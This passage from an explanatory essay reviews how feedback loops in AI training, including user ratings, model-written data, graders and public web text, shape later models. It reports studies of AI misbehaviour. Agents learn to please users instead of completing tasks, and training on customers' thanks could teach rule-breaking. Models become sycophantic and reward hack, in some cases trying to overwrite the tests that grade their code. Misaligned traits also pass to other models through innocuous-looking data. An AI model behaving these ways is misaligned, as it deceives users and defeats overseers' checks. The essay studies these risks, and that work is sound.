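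Kongsilp then had a separate small model judge each attempt from the shopper's reaction alone. The judge's weights were fixed, so the learning model couldn't change the standard. This worked fairly well with shoppers who reacted plainly. With more realistic shoppers, three of five runs collapsed to scores of 0 to 3 after the first night, because the judge treated politeness as approval. One shopper who had received nothing wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me" before leaving, and the judge gave the attempt full marks.

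A later version of the reader first checked whether the reaction clearly judged the result. On recorded reactions, this cut the share of polite complaints and give-ups that it misread as success from 15.8% to 1.0%. Four of five runs then scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, but they slowly declined to between 9 and 22 by day 60, even though at least 90% of their lessons were real successes. They had only about two lessons a day, compared with 20 when training used the true outcome. Kongsilp leaves the cause of the decline open.

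Across 97 two-week runs, the share of failed attempts among a model's lessons correlated at −0.81 with its final score. Part of this correlation comes from the runs that learned from the true outcome, which had no failed attempts among their lessons and all ended at 60 or above. Without those runs, the correlation is −0.61. The correlation is also partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed has only failures to learn from.

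The first night allows a better comparison because all the models started at about the same level. Of the 20 runs that used a separate reader, seven learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those ended with scores of 0 to 3. Only one of the other 13 ended below 28, and it never learned from anything.

The model had learned only the narrow skill of making a purchase. It bought something in 19% of tasks at the start and in 99% after two weeks of learning from true outcomes, but its purchases fit the requests no better than before. The models that collapsed had more or less stopped buying. These runs therefore show that bad examples can destroy a simple skill. Unlike the models in Williams and colleagues' experiments, the shopping model didn't have to discover a way to please anyone before it failed.

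### Thanks for work that wasn't done

Kongsilp's shoppers always knew what they had received. In a second benchmark, τ²-bench, the model acted as a customer service agent and another language model played the customer. The agent had to change bookings and orders in a database that the customer couldn't see.

Here the reader interpreted the customers correctly, but they sincerely thanked the agent for tasks it hadn't completed, so 80% of the conversations the reader accepted were failures. After 30 days of learning from these conversations, the larger of the two models tested went from completing 23% of test tasks to 4%. Models that learned only from true successes also fell, to 13%, apparently because most of their lessons came from one type of task. With three runs of each kind, the gap between 4% and 13% could be due to chance. The difference was clearer on airline tasks, where the models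 that learned from true successes all ended at 35% and those that learned from thanks averaged 2%.

Conversations from before any learning help explain the high share of failures. On tasks for an online retailer, the reader accepted 50% of the successful conversations and only 6% of the failed ones, so a customer's thanks were quite informative. But these small models failed most of the time. If one task in ten succeeds, 1,000 conversations produce 50 accepted successes and 54 accepted failures. A weak model therefore needs a far more reliable signal than a strong one to get lessons of the same quality.

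The airline tasks had a different problem, because the reader accepted 30% of failures but only 6% of successes. This may be because some airline requests break the company's rules, so the agent should refuse them, and customers rarely like being refused. If so, training on thanks would teach the agent to stop following the rules.

### Learning from the next message

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains an agent on whatever follows each of its actions, such as the user's next message or an error from a tool, so users don't have to give ratings. A judge model scores each action as good, bad or unclear. If the message contains a usable correction, such as a complaint that the agent should have checked a file first, the judge turns it into a hint. Training then makes the agent more likely to respond as it would have if it had seen the hint in advance.

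The experiment used three simulated users who worked with mathematics homework. A student wanted answers that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. None revealed these wishes in the opening message, so the agent could satisfy them from the start only if it had learned from earlier sessions. When all three users shared one model, it took an average of 10.3 sessions before its first response suited the user three times in a row. Training on the scores alone took 14.1 sessions, and training on the hints alone took 29.7.

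This is good evidence that ordinary conversation contains enough information to improve an agent quickly, at least by the user's own standard. But the standards were shallow. Grading counted as detailed if it was at least 100 tokens long, and a comment as friendly if it contained a phrase such as "well done!". A model could meet both standards while grading the homework wrongly. The student's wish also shows that an agent can become more useful to one person at the expense of another, here the teacher.

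Wang and colleagues also found gains on tasks with checkable results. Adding a score for each step raised accuracy from 0.19 to 0.25 for an agent that used software tools to solve mathematics problems. The feedback came from the tools and the final answer rather than from a person who might be pleased or polite.

### Simulated users and small models

Experiments with simulated users don't show how often real people reward bad behaviour, and they leave out what users learn later. A real traveller with a false booking will eventually arrive at the hotel and find they have no room, and may then stop using the assistant or warn others. But real users may be easier to exploit in ways that no researcher thought to simulate.

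Repeating such experiments on real people would be expensive and, in the therapy setting, hard to justify. Williams and colleagues point out that some of the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on platforms that publicly said they trained on user feedback. These cases suggest a link, but the platforms also offered companionship and may have attracted more vulnerable people, so we can't conclude that the training was responsible.

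A larger model may hold on to its safety training better, or recognize that it should never follow an instruction to lie about a booking, but it may also be better at working out which users are easy to please. Kongsilp's models had 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights, and a single polite thank-you could ruin one because it had at most six lessons to learn from on the first night. Training on millions of ratings, as a company might, would keep isolated errors from having this effect, but it wouldn't correct errors that all point the same way, because more ratings from polite customers would have the same bias.

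### Usefulness or approval

There is a good case that feedback mostly selects for real usefulness. About 40% of the conversations in Sharma and colleagues' main sample were about software, where users can often run the code to see whether it works. Real users gave lower ratings when they regretted what Claude had led them to do. In Kongsilp's shop, three of the five models that learned from shoppers' verdicts scored between 54 and 61 within seven lessons. Even the manipulative model in the 2% experiment kept giving responsible advice to nearly everyone.

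The evidence that ratings reward approval comes from situations where the user can't see the result or doesn't want to hear about it, such as the live chats about personal conflicts, the false bookings and the failures users thanked the assistant for. This is compatible with the evidence for usefulness, because ratings seem to reward usefulness as far as users can recognize it when they rate, and beyond that, whatever leaves a good impression.

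But approval may not always be a minor influence on a mostly useful assistant, because training responds to differences between responses, and those differences change as models improve. Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 80% of working code and 30% of broken code, and that using a familiar library raises either rate by 5 percentage points. Suppose also that half of the assistant's responses use a familiar library, which doesn't affect whether the code works.

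| | Half of the code works | 99% of the code works |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the share of working code after one round | +22 points | +0.6 points |
| Change in the share of familiar libraries after one round | +2 points | +1.5 points |

While the assistant is weak, training on liked responses mainly makes its code work. Once nearly all of its code works, the same training mainly makes it use familiar libraries. The same users still care ten times as much about working code as about familiar libraries, but they have hardly any broken code left to reject. User feedback could therefore clearly improve an assistant for a long time and then mostly change its style.

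Later evidence could counteract this shift. Kongsilp suggests learning from what people do afterwards, such as returning a product or cancelling a booking, because people don't do these things to be polite. For the coding assistant, the equivalent would be whether a project still runs after three months. By then, though, many other decisions will have affected the project, so it is harder to tell which response deserves credit for the result.

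## What models pass on through the data they write

A model's responses can enter the next model's training data without any record of how people reacted or what the responses led to. The next model may still pick up the habits of the model that wrote them. This is copying if a habit stays about as common as before, and amplification if training and text generation exaggerate it. As in the coding example, neither makes the loop optimize for an outcome in the world. That requires selection by results, where the next model depends on how the outputs turned out.

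### Datasets that fill up with a model's own labels

Taori and Hashimoto (2023) studied this kind of inheritance in *Data Feedback Loops*. Their motivating example is a program that tags photos. Some people tag their photos by hand, others let the program do it, and the program's next version trains on all the photos online.

In the experiments, the first model trains on examples labelled by people. Each round adds m examples labelled by people and k labelled by the latest model, and a new model trains on everything collected so far. To measure bias, the researchers pick a statistic, such as the share of pictures labelled "dog", and compare its average in the original human data and in the model's output. If the gap grows over the rounds, the loop is amplifying the bias.

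Suppose a set of photos shows women who could be either doctors or nurses, with nothing in the pictures to indicate which, and two-thirds of the existing labels are "nurse". A classifier trained to minimize errors will label every new photo "nurse". If there are as many new photos as old ones, 83% of the combined labels will then be "nurse". A model that randomly labels two-thirds of the new photos "nurse" makes more mistakes (44% instead of 33%), but it keeps the share of "nurse" labels at two-thirds. This is why models whose outputs resemble samples from their training data stay stable.

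Taori and Hashimoto call a training method uniformly faithful if its models' bias stays within a small error δ of the bias in their training data. They prove that if δ doesn't grow with the dataset, total amplification under such a method never exceeds δ(m + k)/m, no matter how many rounds follow.

The coding example shows where the formula comes from. Suppose people use library A in 55% of their code, and each new assistant uses it 2 percentage points more often than its training data do. If A's share of the data settles at D percent, newly added code must have that same share:

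D = (55m + (D + 2)k)/(m + k), which gives D = 55 + 2k/m.

The assistant itself ends up 2 points higher. A's share settles at 59% if people write half of the new code and at 65% if they write a fifth. If they write none, it keeps rising.

In one experiment, an image classifier trained on data that were 50% dogs remained stable, drifting by only 0.3 percentage points over 90 rounds when models supplied half of the new labels and by 0.8 points when they supplied 80%. Its accuracy improved because the dataset grew tenfold. Another experiment, in which a model labelled the sex of people in photos of activities, was unstable. For activities that the data associate with women, such as cooking, 70% of the labels in the data were "female". The model initially predicted "female" 90% of the time, and at least 95% of the time after 16 rounds. For activities associated with men, the predictions became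 more male, so the feedback exaggerated whichever sex was already the majority.

When language models train on model-written text, how much their biases grow depends heavily on how the software picks words. Taori and Hashimoto fine-tuned a small language model, GPT-2, on sentences from the web. With beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation, the average number of quotation marks in an output rose from 2.5 to 5.7 over successive rounds of training. With random sampling from the more likely words, it rose from 0.4 to 0.6. The human text averaged 0.1. Assistants normally sample their words too, so their biases should stay fairly stable when models are simply trained to copy their text. I expect less stability where later training has already made a model produce its most likely choice much more often than that choice appeared in the data.

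Every label went into the dataset whether or not it was right, so none of this is selection by results. Taori and Hashimoto point out that real people post the outputs they like, which would add the kind of selection that the theorems on curated retraining describe.

### Chains of models without enough human data

Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, tested harsher conditions. In one set of experiments, each classifier learned from labels assigned by its predecessor. In another, image generators also trained on their predecessors' images. With pictures of digits, coloured to create a majority and a minority group, a chain of classifiers lost 10 to 15% of its accuracy over 40 generations and treated the two groups less equally. With photographs of celebrities, a chain of generators eventually stopped producing images of the minority group.

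Some chains converged on odd outputs. One generator of coloured digits ended up producing a shape like an 8, or like all the digits overlaid. The researchers had divided the digits into two classes, those below 5 and the rest, so an 8 meant that the higher class had taken over. Nothing had rewarded high digits, though someone who saw only the last generation could easily have concluded otherwise.

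The decline was also easy to miss. When Wyllie and colleagues scored each classifier against labels from its predecessor, as an unsuspecting developer might, accuracy looked close to 100%.

An even mix of real and synthetic data slowed the collapse a lot. But the researchers also let the models affect the real data, by drawing real examples in proportion to the previous model's predictions for each group. This imitates people abandoning a service that works badly for them. Such feedback through people works against correction, because when a model serves a group badly, the next model gets less useful data about that group.

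Language can lose its rare forms in the same way. *Losing our Tail, Again* (Vanmassenhove, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which the French word *présidentes* (female presidents) disappeared as translation systems were repeatedly trained. The word is correct and sometimes necessary, but it was rare.

### Learning from other companies' models

Public text includes the output of many models, so a model trained on it can inherit habits from competing models as well as its predecessor. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026), in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, fine-tuned one copy of a small Llama model on science questions and another on school mathematics, and trained both on the same set of books. They then trained both models over 15 generations on a mix of the models' original data and text the two had written.

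The table shows each model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the correct text, so lower is better.

| | At the start | No model-written text | Half model-written | All model-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science model on science | 2.8 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Mathematics model on mathematics | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Science model on mathematics | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Mathematics model on science | 3.7 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

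With an even mix, each model improved at the other's subject and lost almost nothing in its own. Their answers to science prompts also became more alike, with similarity rising from 0.73 to 0.88 on a scale where 1 means identical. Without model-written text, similarity fell slightly to 0.70.

Learning from another model's text is a useful form of copying, in which nobody scores the text or checks what it led to. It can still carry a bias from one company's models to another's. If several coding assistants learn from the same public code, a preference for library A could spread from one to the others, leaving less variety between companies for any later selection to act on.

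### A preference hidden in lists of numbers

In all these experiments the inherited habit was visible in the data. Cloud, Le and colleagues found that it needn't be, in work that *Nature* published in 2026. They called the effect subliminal learning. The basic experiment goes like this:

1. The researchers instruct a model, the teacher, to love owls, and ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
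2. They discard any answer that contains something other than correctly formatted numbers.
3. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining lists.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal and compare its answers with those of a student whose teacher had no such instruction.

The first student names owls much more often. Cloud and colleagues got similar results when the training data was computer code or written reasoning instead of numbers, and when the trait passed on was misaligned behaviour instead of a favourite animal.

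van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with models anyone can download and tried new preferences. Their most striking result came from Qwen, a Chinese model. After training on 10,000 number lists from a teacher that loved Donald Trump, it named him in about 78% of its answers. The comparison student named him in 0.06%. Filtering would be hard, because a simple statistical classifier could barely tell a biased teacher's lists from ordinary ones.

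But the effect was inconsistent. Student models whose teachers preferred elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the comparison students did. Chess moves transmitted preferences more weakly than numbers did, and Ministral hardly changed.

### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues explain the effect by the weights that teacher and student have in common at the start. A simplified version of the argument takes only a few lines. Suppose both begin with the same weights, and the teacher then acquires its trait through a small change Δ to them. On any given prompt, this shifts the teacher's output by about JΔ, where J is a matrix that records how much each output number responds to each weight. Now train the student to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's. Its first step is proportional to JᵀJΔ, and the overlap between this step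 and the teacher's own change is

Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|²,

which is never negative. So imitating the teacher on any prompt at all, including a list of numbers, moves the student towards the teacher's weights or leaves it no further away in that direction. A student with different starting weights has a different J, and the guarantee disappears.

A model can gain an ability by imitating another model even when the training steps are only slightly aligned with that ability. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026), a small network was trained to imitate a teacher network's outputs that didn't represent any digit. It learned to recognise handwritten digits with 55% accuracy, where guessing would give about 10%. The training steps pointed towards better digit recognition 78% of the time, but their average alignment with it was below 0.01 on a scale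 from −1 to 1.

The argument doesn't quite fit a teacher that was only instructed to love owls, because its weights never changed. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) explain this case in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that such an instruction acts much like a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to the model's internal activity, and that fine-tuning on the teacher's lists gives the student a similar vector. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote its lists, the student picked up almost none of the preference.

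This also helps predict which preferences students will inherit. Adding the vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs directly to Qwen had no effect on its favourite animal, and students didn't inherit those preferences either. Since different models represent the same idea with different numbers, one model's vector is of little use in predicting another's lists.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) gives further evidence that the signal depends on details of the weights and not on meaning. Adding random noise to the weights of teachers and students made the transfer 1.9 times as strong in Gemma, a Google model, and 1.3 times as strong in Llama.

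### How far the effect reaches

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, doubt that subliminal learning matters much outside the laboratory. Most of the experiments use LoRA, which saves computing resources by leaving a model's weights fixed and training a small add-on. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the wording of the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. One Qwen student named wolves in 50% of its answers under the prompt it had trained with, and in 13% with no prompt, not far above the original 9%.

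Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find transfer when they trained all the weights of Pythia, a small model. They also tested whether teacher and student need the same starting weights. The table shows how many students were more likely to name the target animal than every comparison student was. By chance, this would rarely happen in more than about 5% of runs.

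| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison | Their median rise in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Transfer doesn't strictly require the two models to have the same starting weights, but for number lists, having them makes an enormous difference. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after training long enough to damage the student's language ability, so the effect may be even smaller in practice.

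Another training method makes the starting weights less important. Companies often build a small model by training it to match a larger one's probabilities for every possible next word, which contain far more information than the text alone. When Tang and colleagues did this, a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and using the same model for both gave no consistent advantage. This is partly because a teacher that prefers bears gives words related to bears a higher probability even where the text never mentions bears.

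The amount of data is another limit. According to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026), demonstrations usually rely on tens of thousands of examples, which would be no obstacle for a company. The method in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) could approximately reconstruct the teacher's instruction even from data that had hardly changed the students, so a failed transfer doesn't show that the data are clean.

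Models can pass on harmful traits through data, as well as harmless ones like a favourite animal. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) started from a version of GPT-4.1 that became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on unpopular aesthetic preferences. After fine-tuning on what that model wrote about itself, ordinary GPT-4.1 showed misalignment at a slightly higher rate than that model had.

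A teacher model passes on a trait such as a love of owls by copying, whether or not the trait has been useful. This copying could still matter in a loop that selects by results. Suppose a developer collects code from two variants of the coding assistant, one of which also flatters its users, and keeps only code from projects that survive. If the flattering variant happens to write better code, the next model may train mostly on that code and inherit the flattery, even though the files contain none. Biologists call it hitchhiking when a trait spreads because it is linked to another that selection favours. With only one variant, the filter would have no differences in flattery to act on. The experiments so far cover single steps from teacher to student, so they don't measure how often this would happen in a real loop.

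### Models as graders of model-written text

Developers also use AI models to score responses or choose training examples. A grader might favour text that resembles its own or that a closely related model wrote, perhaps just because such text is more familiar to it. This would be selection in the full mathematical sense, but it would favour resemblance to the grader rather than good results.

Even a slight preference could have a large effect over many rounds. Suppose a grader compares pairs of equally good responses and picks the one in its own style 55% of the time. While that style is rare, its share grows by about 10% a round. Under the assumptions of the earlier 5% example, it would go from 1% of outputs to more than half in fewer than 50 rounds. If each new model also becomes the next grader, the grading standard changes with the model, and nothing outside the loop keeps it fixed. Kongsilp's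 shopping models had a similar problem when they reviewed their own work. A grader from another company would be more independent, though less so if the two companies' models have been trained on each other's text.

Consistency training is a related way for a model to supply its own standard. It teaches a model to give similar answers to related questions, or across repeated attempts at the same question, usually without any outside check on which answer is right. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied seven of these methods to 108 models deliberately fine-tuned to misbehave. Sycophancy generally got worse, while reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, generally became rarer.

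A method that only reinforced a model's existing behaviour would have made both worse. Africa and Mani's evidence suggests that the process of producing the new training answers shifts the model's behaviour more than the rule for choosing among those answers does. The effect is therefore mostly amplification and suppression, and user reactions and real-world events played no part in it.

### Text about how AI behaves

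A model's training data also contain descriptions of AI, in news reports, safety research and science fiction. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues tested whether descriptions alone can change a model's behaviour. They wrote two sets of documents that discussed reward hacking without giving examples of it. In one set, Anthropic's Claude often reward hacks, and in the other it never does. Training one of the team's most capable models on the first set raised its rate of reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1%, while training it on the second set instead lowered the rate to 3.5%.

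Realistic later training removed the worst effects, such as attempts to overwrite the tests that graded the model's code, but some milder ones survived. In an experiment more relevant to selection, Hu and colleagues took models that showed very little reward-seeking and trained them in a simple environment that rewarded hacking. All of them hacked more afterwards. Those previously trained on documents describing Claude as a reward hacker also reasoned about reward substantially more often. The documents may have left a tendency that was barely detectable until the models were rewarded for hacking.

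In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They varied only the text about AI, adding synthetic documents that made up about 1% of the data. The models then chose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios on topics such as deception or avoiding shutdown. The table gives the share of bad choices.

| Training text | Scenarios that the added documents covered | Other scenarios |
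|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a far larger effect than the bad ones, and only the good ones changed behaviour in scenarios that no document covered. After further training to be helpful and safe, and when prompted to behave that way, the model trained on good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on bad examples also ended up better than the one trained on ordinary text, perhaps because having seen bad behaviour made it easier to train away.

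Choosing between two written options is very different from working as an agent, however. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers trained a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models, on 230,000 documents from the same collection between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Multiple-choice answers shifted in the expected direction, but by less. When the model was tested as an agent, the average results were about the same with good documents, bad documents or no extra documents. In most cases, the later reinforcement learning mattered more than the documents.

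This weakens the case for a strong form of inheritance but doesn't settle the question, since OpenAI tried only one kind of document at one stage of training. Forethought, a research organisation, argues in *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* that the behaviour companies choose for today's models will strongly influence later, more powerful ones. Text about AI is one way this could happen. Current evidence suggests that such text has little effect on what agents do, but it may have more effect on how a model, before other training begins, expects an AI to behave.

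Researchers commissioned the documents in these experiments, so no model's actions influenced them. Outside experiments, what people write about an AI depends on what it has done. Suppose library A turns out to be faulty and hundreds of articles report that AI assistants keep using it. If the next model learns its habits from these articles, it may use A more often because A failed. The feedback loop would then respond to the failure without correcting it. Articles about an assistant that noticed the same fault and switched to library B might have the opposite effect.

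## Which feedback channels operate today, and what each would favour

An AI assistant's effects can reach the training of a later model through records such as news articles about the assistant, ratings, logged chats, public code and sales figures. Privacy policies show which of these a company may use, but the company may never have trained on them. Summaries of training content are better evidence. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, every provider of a general-purpose AI model must publish one, using a standard template. The template includes questions about whether the provider trained the model on user interactions and AI-generated data.

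### What companies may use, and what they have used

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) examined developers' privacy policies and found that every developer it covered used people's chats for training by default. Most, but not all, let users opt out.

OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* allows the company to train on what individuals do in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent, unless they opt out. It does not train on data from business products or the API, through which other companies' software uses its models, unless the customer opts in. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the company did train the model on user data from ChatGPT and Codex, but not on conversations with GPT-6 Astra itself, which was not yet on sale.

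xAI answered yes to both questions in its *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026). Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists users' interactions with the model among its training data, and Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) names chats with the Gemini Apps. Business customers are again an exception. Google Cloud stated in September 2025 that its version of Gemini did not train on their prompts or the model's responses. Meta says it uses public Facebook and Instagram posts and people's interactions with its AI features, though its statement covers its AI in general, not a particular model.

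Anthropic made the most recent change to its position on training on user data. In July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator User Privacy* (2025) compared seven developers and found that only Anthropic did not train on users' inputs by default. That autumn, Anthropic introduced a policy that allows training on consumers' chats and coding sessions. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, this depends on the user's choice, except for conversations flagged for safety review, and separate terms cover commercial products. The page shows that Anthropic may train on this data, but not which Claude models have learned from it.

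Since business data are mostly excluded, the conversations available for training come largely from personal accounts. The models also serve businesses, so a habit that personal users reward can end up in corporate software. The line between personal and business use is less clear for programmers, because a professional who uses Codex or Claude Code on a personal plan counts as a consumer.

None of these documents shows how much any channel matters. Maynard compared summaries for eleven models, and six reported more than 10 trillion tokens of text, the top size band, which has no upper limit. Grok 4.5 shares that band with an open model of three billion parameters. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* assessed 80 summaries and found many vague or incomplete. We know that ChatGPT conversations helped train GPT-6 Astra, but not whether they were a tiny part of the data or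 the main material for its last stage of training.

### Seven channels

In the table, "documented" means a company has described using the records, and "inferred" means the route exists but its effect on a later model is a deduction. The delays are rough, and several are estimated from release dates.

| Channel | What it records | Who filters it | Delay | Evidence | What it would favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
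| Ratings and paired choices | Thumbs, preferred answers, rated conversations | Users who choose to rate, then the developer | Weeks to years | Documented for GPT-4o | Answers that please when people rate them |
| Implicit signals | Kept edits, return visits | Mostly software | Hours to months | Documented at Cursor, otherwise largely inferred | Work that people keep, and reasons to come back |
| Conversations and agent sessions | Requests, responses, files, test results | Privacy settings, then the developer | Weeks to a year | Use documented, effect inferred | Existing habits, or success within a session |
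| Synthetic data and AI graders | Model-written examples and scores | The developer and its models | Days to months | Synthetic data documented, effect of deployment inferred | Existing habits and the grader's tastes |
| Public web | Text and code that people publish | Publishers, site owners, data filters | Months or longer | Inferred | Whatever is common and looks good |
| Choice among candidates | Test results, rankings, revenue | Managers and customers | Days to a year | A/B tests documented, the rest inferred | Broad appeal, plus the winner's other traits |
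| Models working on successors | Code, experiments, training tasks | Researchers and automated tests | Days to months | Use documented, inherited bias inferred | Higher scores, reached in the model's usual way |

### Ratings, kept edits and return visits

AI companies can use more of people's data from rated conversations than from unrated ones. If someone has opted out of training but clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down in ChatGPT, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation. Anthropic also has a separate rule for rated conversations, which it stores in full for up to five years and may use for training.

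This channel could be slow because feedback can be stored for years. A complaint from December 2026 could still be on file in late 2031, long after the model that caused it is out of date. The delay can also be short, as with the GPT-4o update that used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data.

Paired choices have an advantage over thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. When a user picks between two answers to one request, the subject and the user's mood are the same for both, so only the difference between the answers can affect the choice. With thumbs ratings, a developer compares different conversations, so if people who build hobby websites rate generously and often ask for library A, A will look better than it is.

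Implicit signals, such as whether people keep an edit, are less likely to be distorted by users' politeness. Cursor, a code editor, trains on such signals. The larger companies have published less about whether they do the same. OpenAI tells API customers who agree to share their data that the data will help identify usage patterns, measure quality and inform later training. That could include signals such as kept edits, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI rewards them.

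The option an implicit signal favours depends on why people behave as they do. Suppose projects that use A break every week, and their owners return to the assistant each time, while projects that use B need help once a month. A developer who rewards return visits would give A more than four times as much credit as B because A breaks more often. Kept edits are a better sign of usefulness, but users decide whether to keep an edit within seconds or minutes, so a fault that appears in the third month can't affect that decision.

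### Conversations and agent sessions

"We train on your conversations" can mean at least three things, and they have very different consequences for a shared bias:

- The developer may take only the users' requests and have a new model answer them afresh. The old model's preference for A then has no direct way back, except through project files that already contain A.
- It may train the new model to imitate the old responses, which copies the preference.
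- It may use what happened next, such as a correction or a failed test, to decide which responses to reinforce. Only this adds selection by results.

OpenAI's policy permits it to use prompts, responses and other content such as images and files. The summary for GPT-6 Astra doesn't separate them. The channel's existence is well documented, but its effect is almost entirely unknown.

Agent sessions contain more information about results than ordinary chats do. OpenAI has a separate setting for whether it may train on the full environments in which Codex works, and changing the ordinary ChatGPT setting doesn't affect it. An environment can include the project's files and test output, so an AI developer could check whether the agent's code worked instead of relying on the user's reaction. But the record ends with the session, so training on it would favour code that passes its tests then, without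 rewarding code that still works months later.

The delay between collecting data and releasing a model trained on it can be short. OpenAI collected the last data for GPT-6 Astra no later than 6 August 2026 and released the model in the EU on 3 September, four weeks later. xAI says its latest data for Grok 4.5 dates from June 2026, and it released the model on 14 July, two to six weeks later. Neither company specifies which data came last, so these dates show how quickly a conversation could have an effect, and the typical delay may be much longer. xAI also says it continuously refines Grok 4.5 on new data.

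A model that learned while people used it would shorten the loop further. Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* reported in January 2026 that Google was exploring whether models could keep learning "out in the wild" after training. In the earlier table's terms, such a model could go through 95 rounds of selection before its developer had planned the next release.

### Text and scores from other models

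By their own account, three of the five companies routinely train on model-written data. OpenAI generated synthetic data for GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, along with specialized internal and third-party models. xAI used Grok, and Google used Gemini 3 models.

OpenAI describes adding synthetic data in languages, tasks and formats where specialized material is scarce. Those areas have the least human text to constrain a model's habits, so an overall percentage of synthetic data would be misleading even if companies published one.

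In the earlier example, people use library A 55% of the time and each new assistant exaggerates its training data by 2 percentage points. If 5% of all new examples are synthetic, the assistant settles at about 57%. But the synthetic share might be 90% in a minor programming language, where the assistant would settle at 75%. A developer who looked only at the average could conclude that synthetic data had hardly any effect.

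How the models are related also affects how easily hidden preferences pass between them. OpenAI states that GPT-6 Astra is not a modification of an earlier model. Google describes each later member of the Gemini 3 Pro family, up to Gemini 3.5 Flash, as based on Gemini 3 Pro. If they started from its weights, preferences should pass between them much more easily. Google may also mean something looser, such as training a small model to match a larger one's probabilities, which Tang and colleagues found can also pass on preferences.

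Synthetic data become part of a closed loop when deployment affects which model writes them, which requests it answers, or which answers are kept for training. For example, a company could have its most popular assistant write training examples for the next one. Users' preferences would then influence the new model even if it never trained on their conversations.

AI graders can pass on users' preferences in a similar way. A grader trained on user ratings applies the preferences it learned from them to millions of decisions that no user saw.

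### AI text on the public web

The web channel needs no permission from the assistant's users. An AI company may be barred from training on a business customer's session, but if the customer publishes the resulting code, a crawler (a program that collects web pages) can find it. OpenAI's crawler collected material for GPT-6 Astra until May 2026, at least three months before release. Google gives Gemini 3 Pro's knowledge cut-off as January 2025 and its release date as November 2025, about ten months later.

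OpenAI's crawl goes back to about March 2013, almost ten years before ChatGPT appeared. Pages collected before then contain practically nothing written by modern assistants, so they can serve as reference data. xAI's own crawl for Grok 4.5 began in January 2024. It will have picked up many older pages, but their collection dates can't show that they predate AI assistants. xAI also trains on data from other sources, which may include older archives.

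OpenAI says it filters the data it collects for quality, safety, duplicates, personal information, illegal content and sites known for piracy, and Google and xAI describe similar steps. None of the three lists a filter for AI-written text in its summary, and a general quality filter could raise or lower the share of such text. Suppose assistants write 30% of new public code, and a quality filter keeps 60% of it because it is tidy and well commented, but only 40% of the rest. AI code would then make up 39% of what remains. This selection for polish would occur even if tidy code failed as often as untidy code.

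Some websites also refuse to let AI companies use their text, and OpenAI and Google respect the instructions that site owners leave for crawlers. This protects the owners' rights, but if publishers of carefully edited human writing are the most likely to refuse, the web text still available for training includes less independent writing to counteract a model's habits.

Social media may be the shortest path from a model's outputs back into training data. Grok posts publicly on X, and xAI lists social media posts among the training data for Grok 4.5. Its summary doesn't mention removing Grok's own posts. If they stay in, the next model can learn from what Grok wrote and from how people replied, including jokes and outrage. Meta uses public Facebook and Instagram posts, so something similar could happen when people post text that its assistant wrote.

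The web is a poor source of information about failure, because broken projects often stay online for years after their owners abandon them, and crawlers collect their code along with code that works. For library A, training on crawled code is therefore closer to copying than to retraining on outcomes. There is some selection, since popular projects are copied and discussed more, but it would favour A for being familiar as well as for being reliable.

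### Choosing which model to release, and which to buy

Developers and customers also choose between whole models. The developer's choice can depend on an A/B test, as at OpenAI, or on a public leaderboard. On a common kind of leaderboard, visitors vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, and the site ranks models by their wins. If a company tries ten variants and releases the top scorer, habits found only in the other nine don't reach users.

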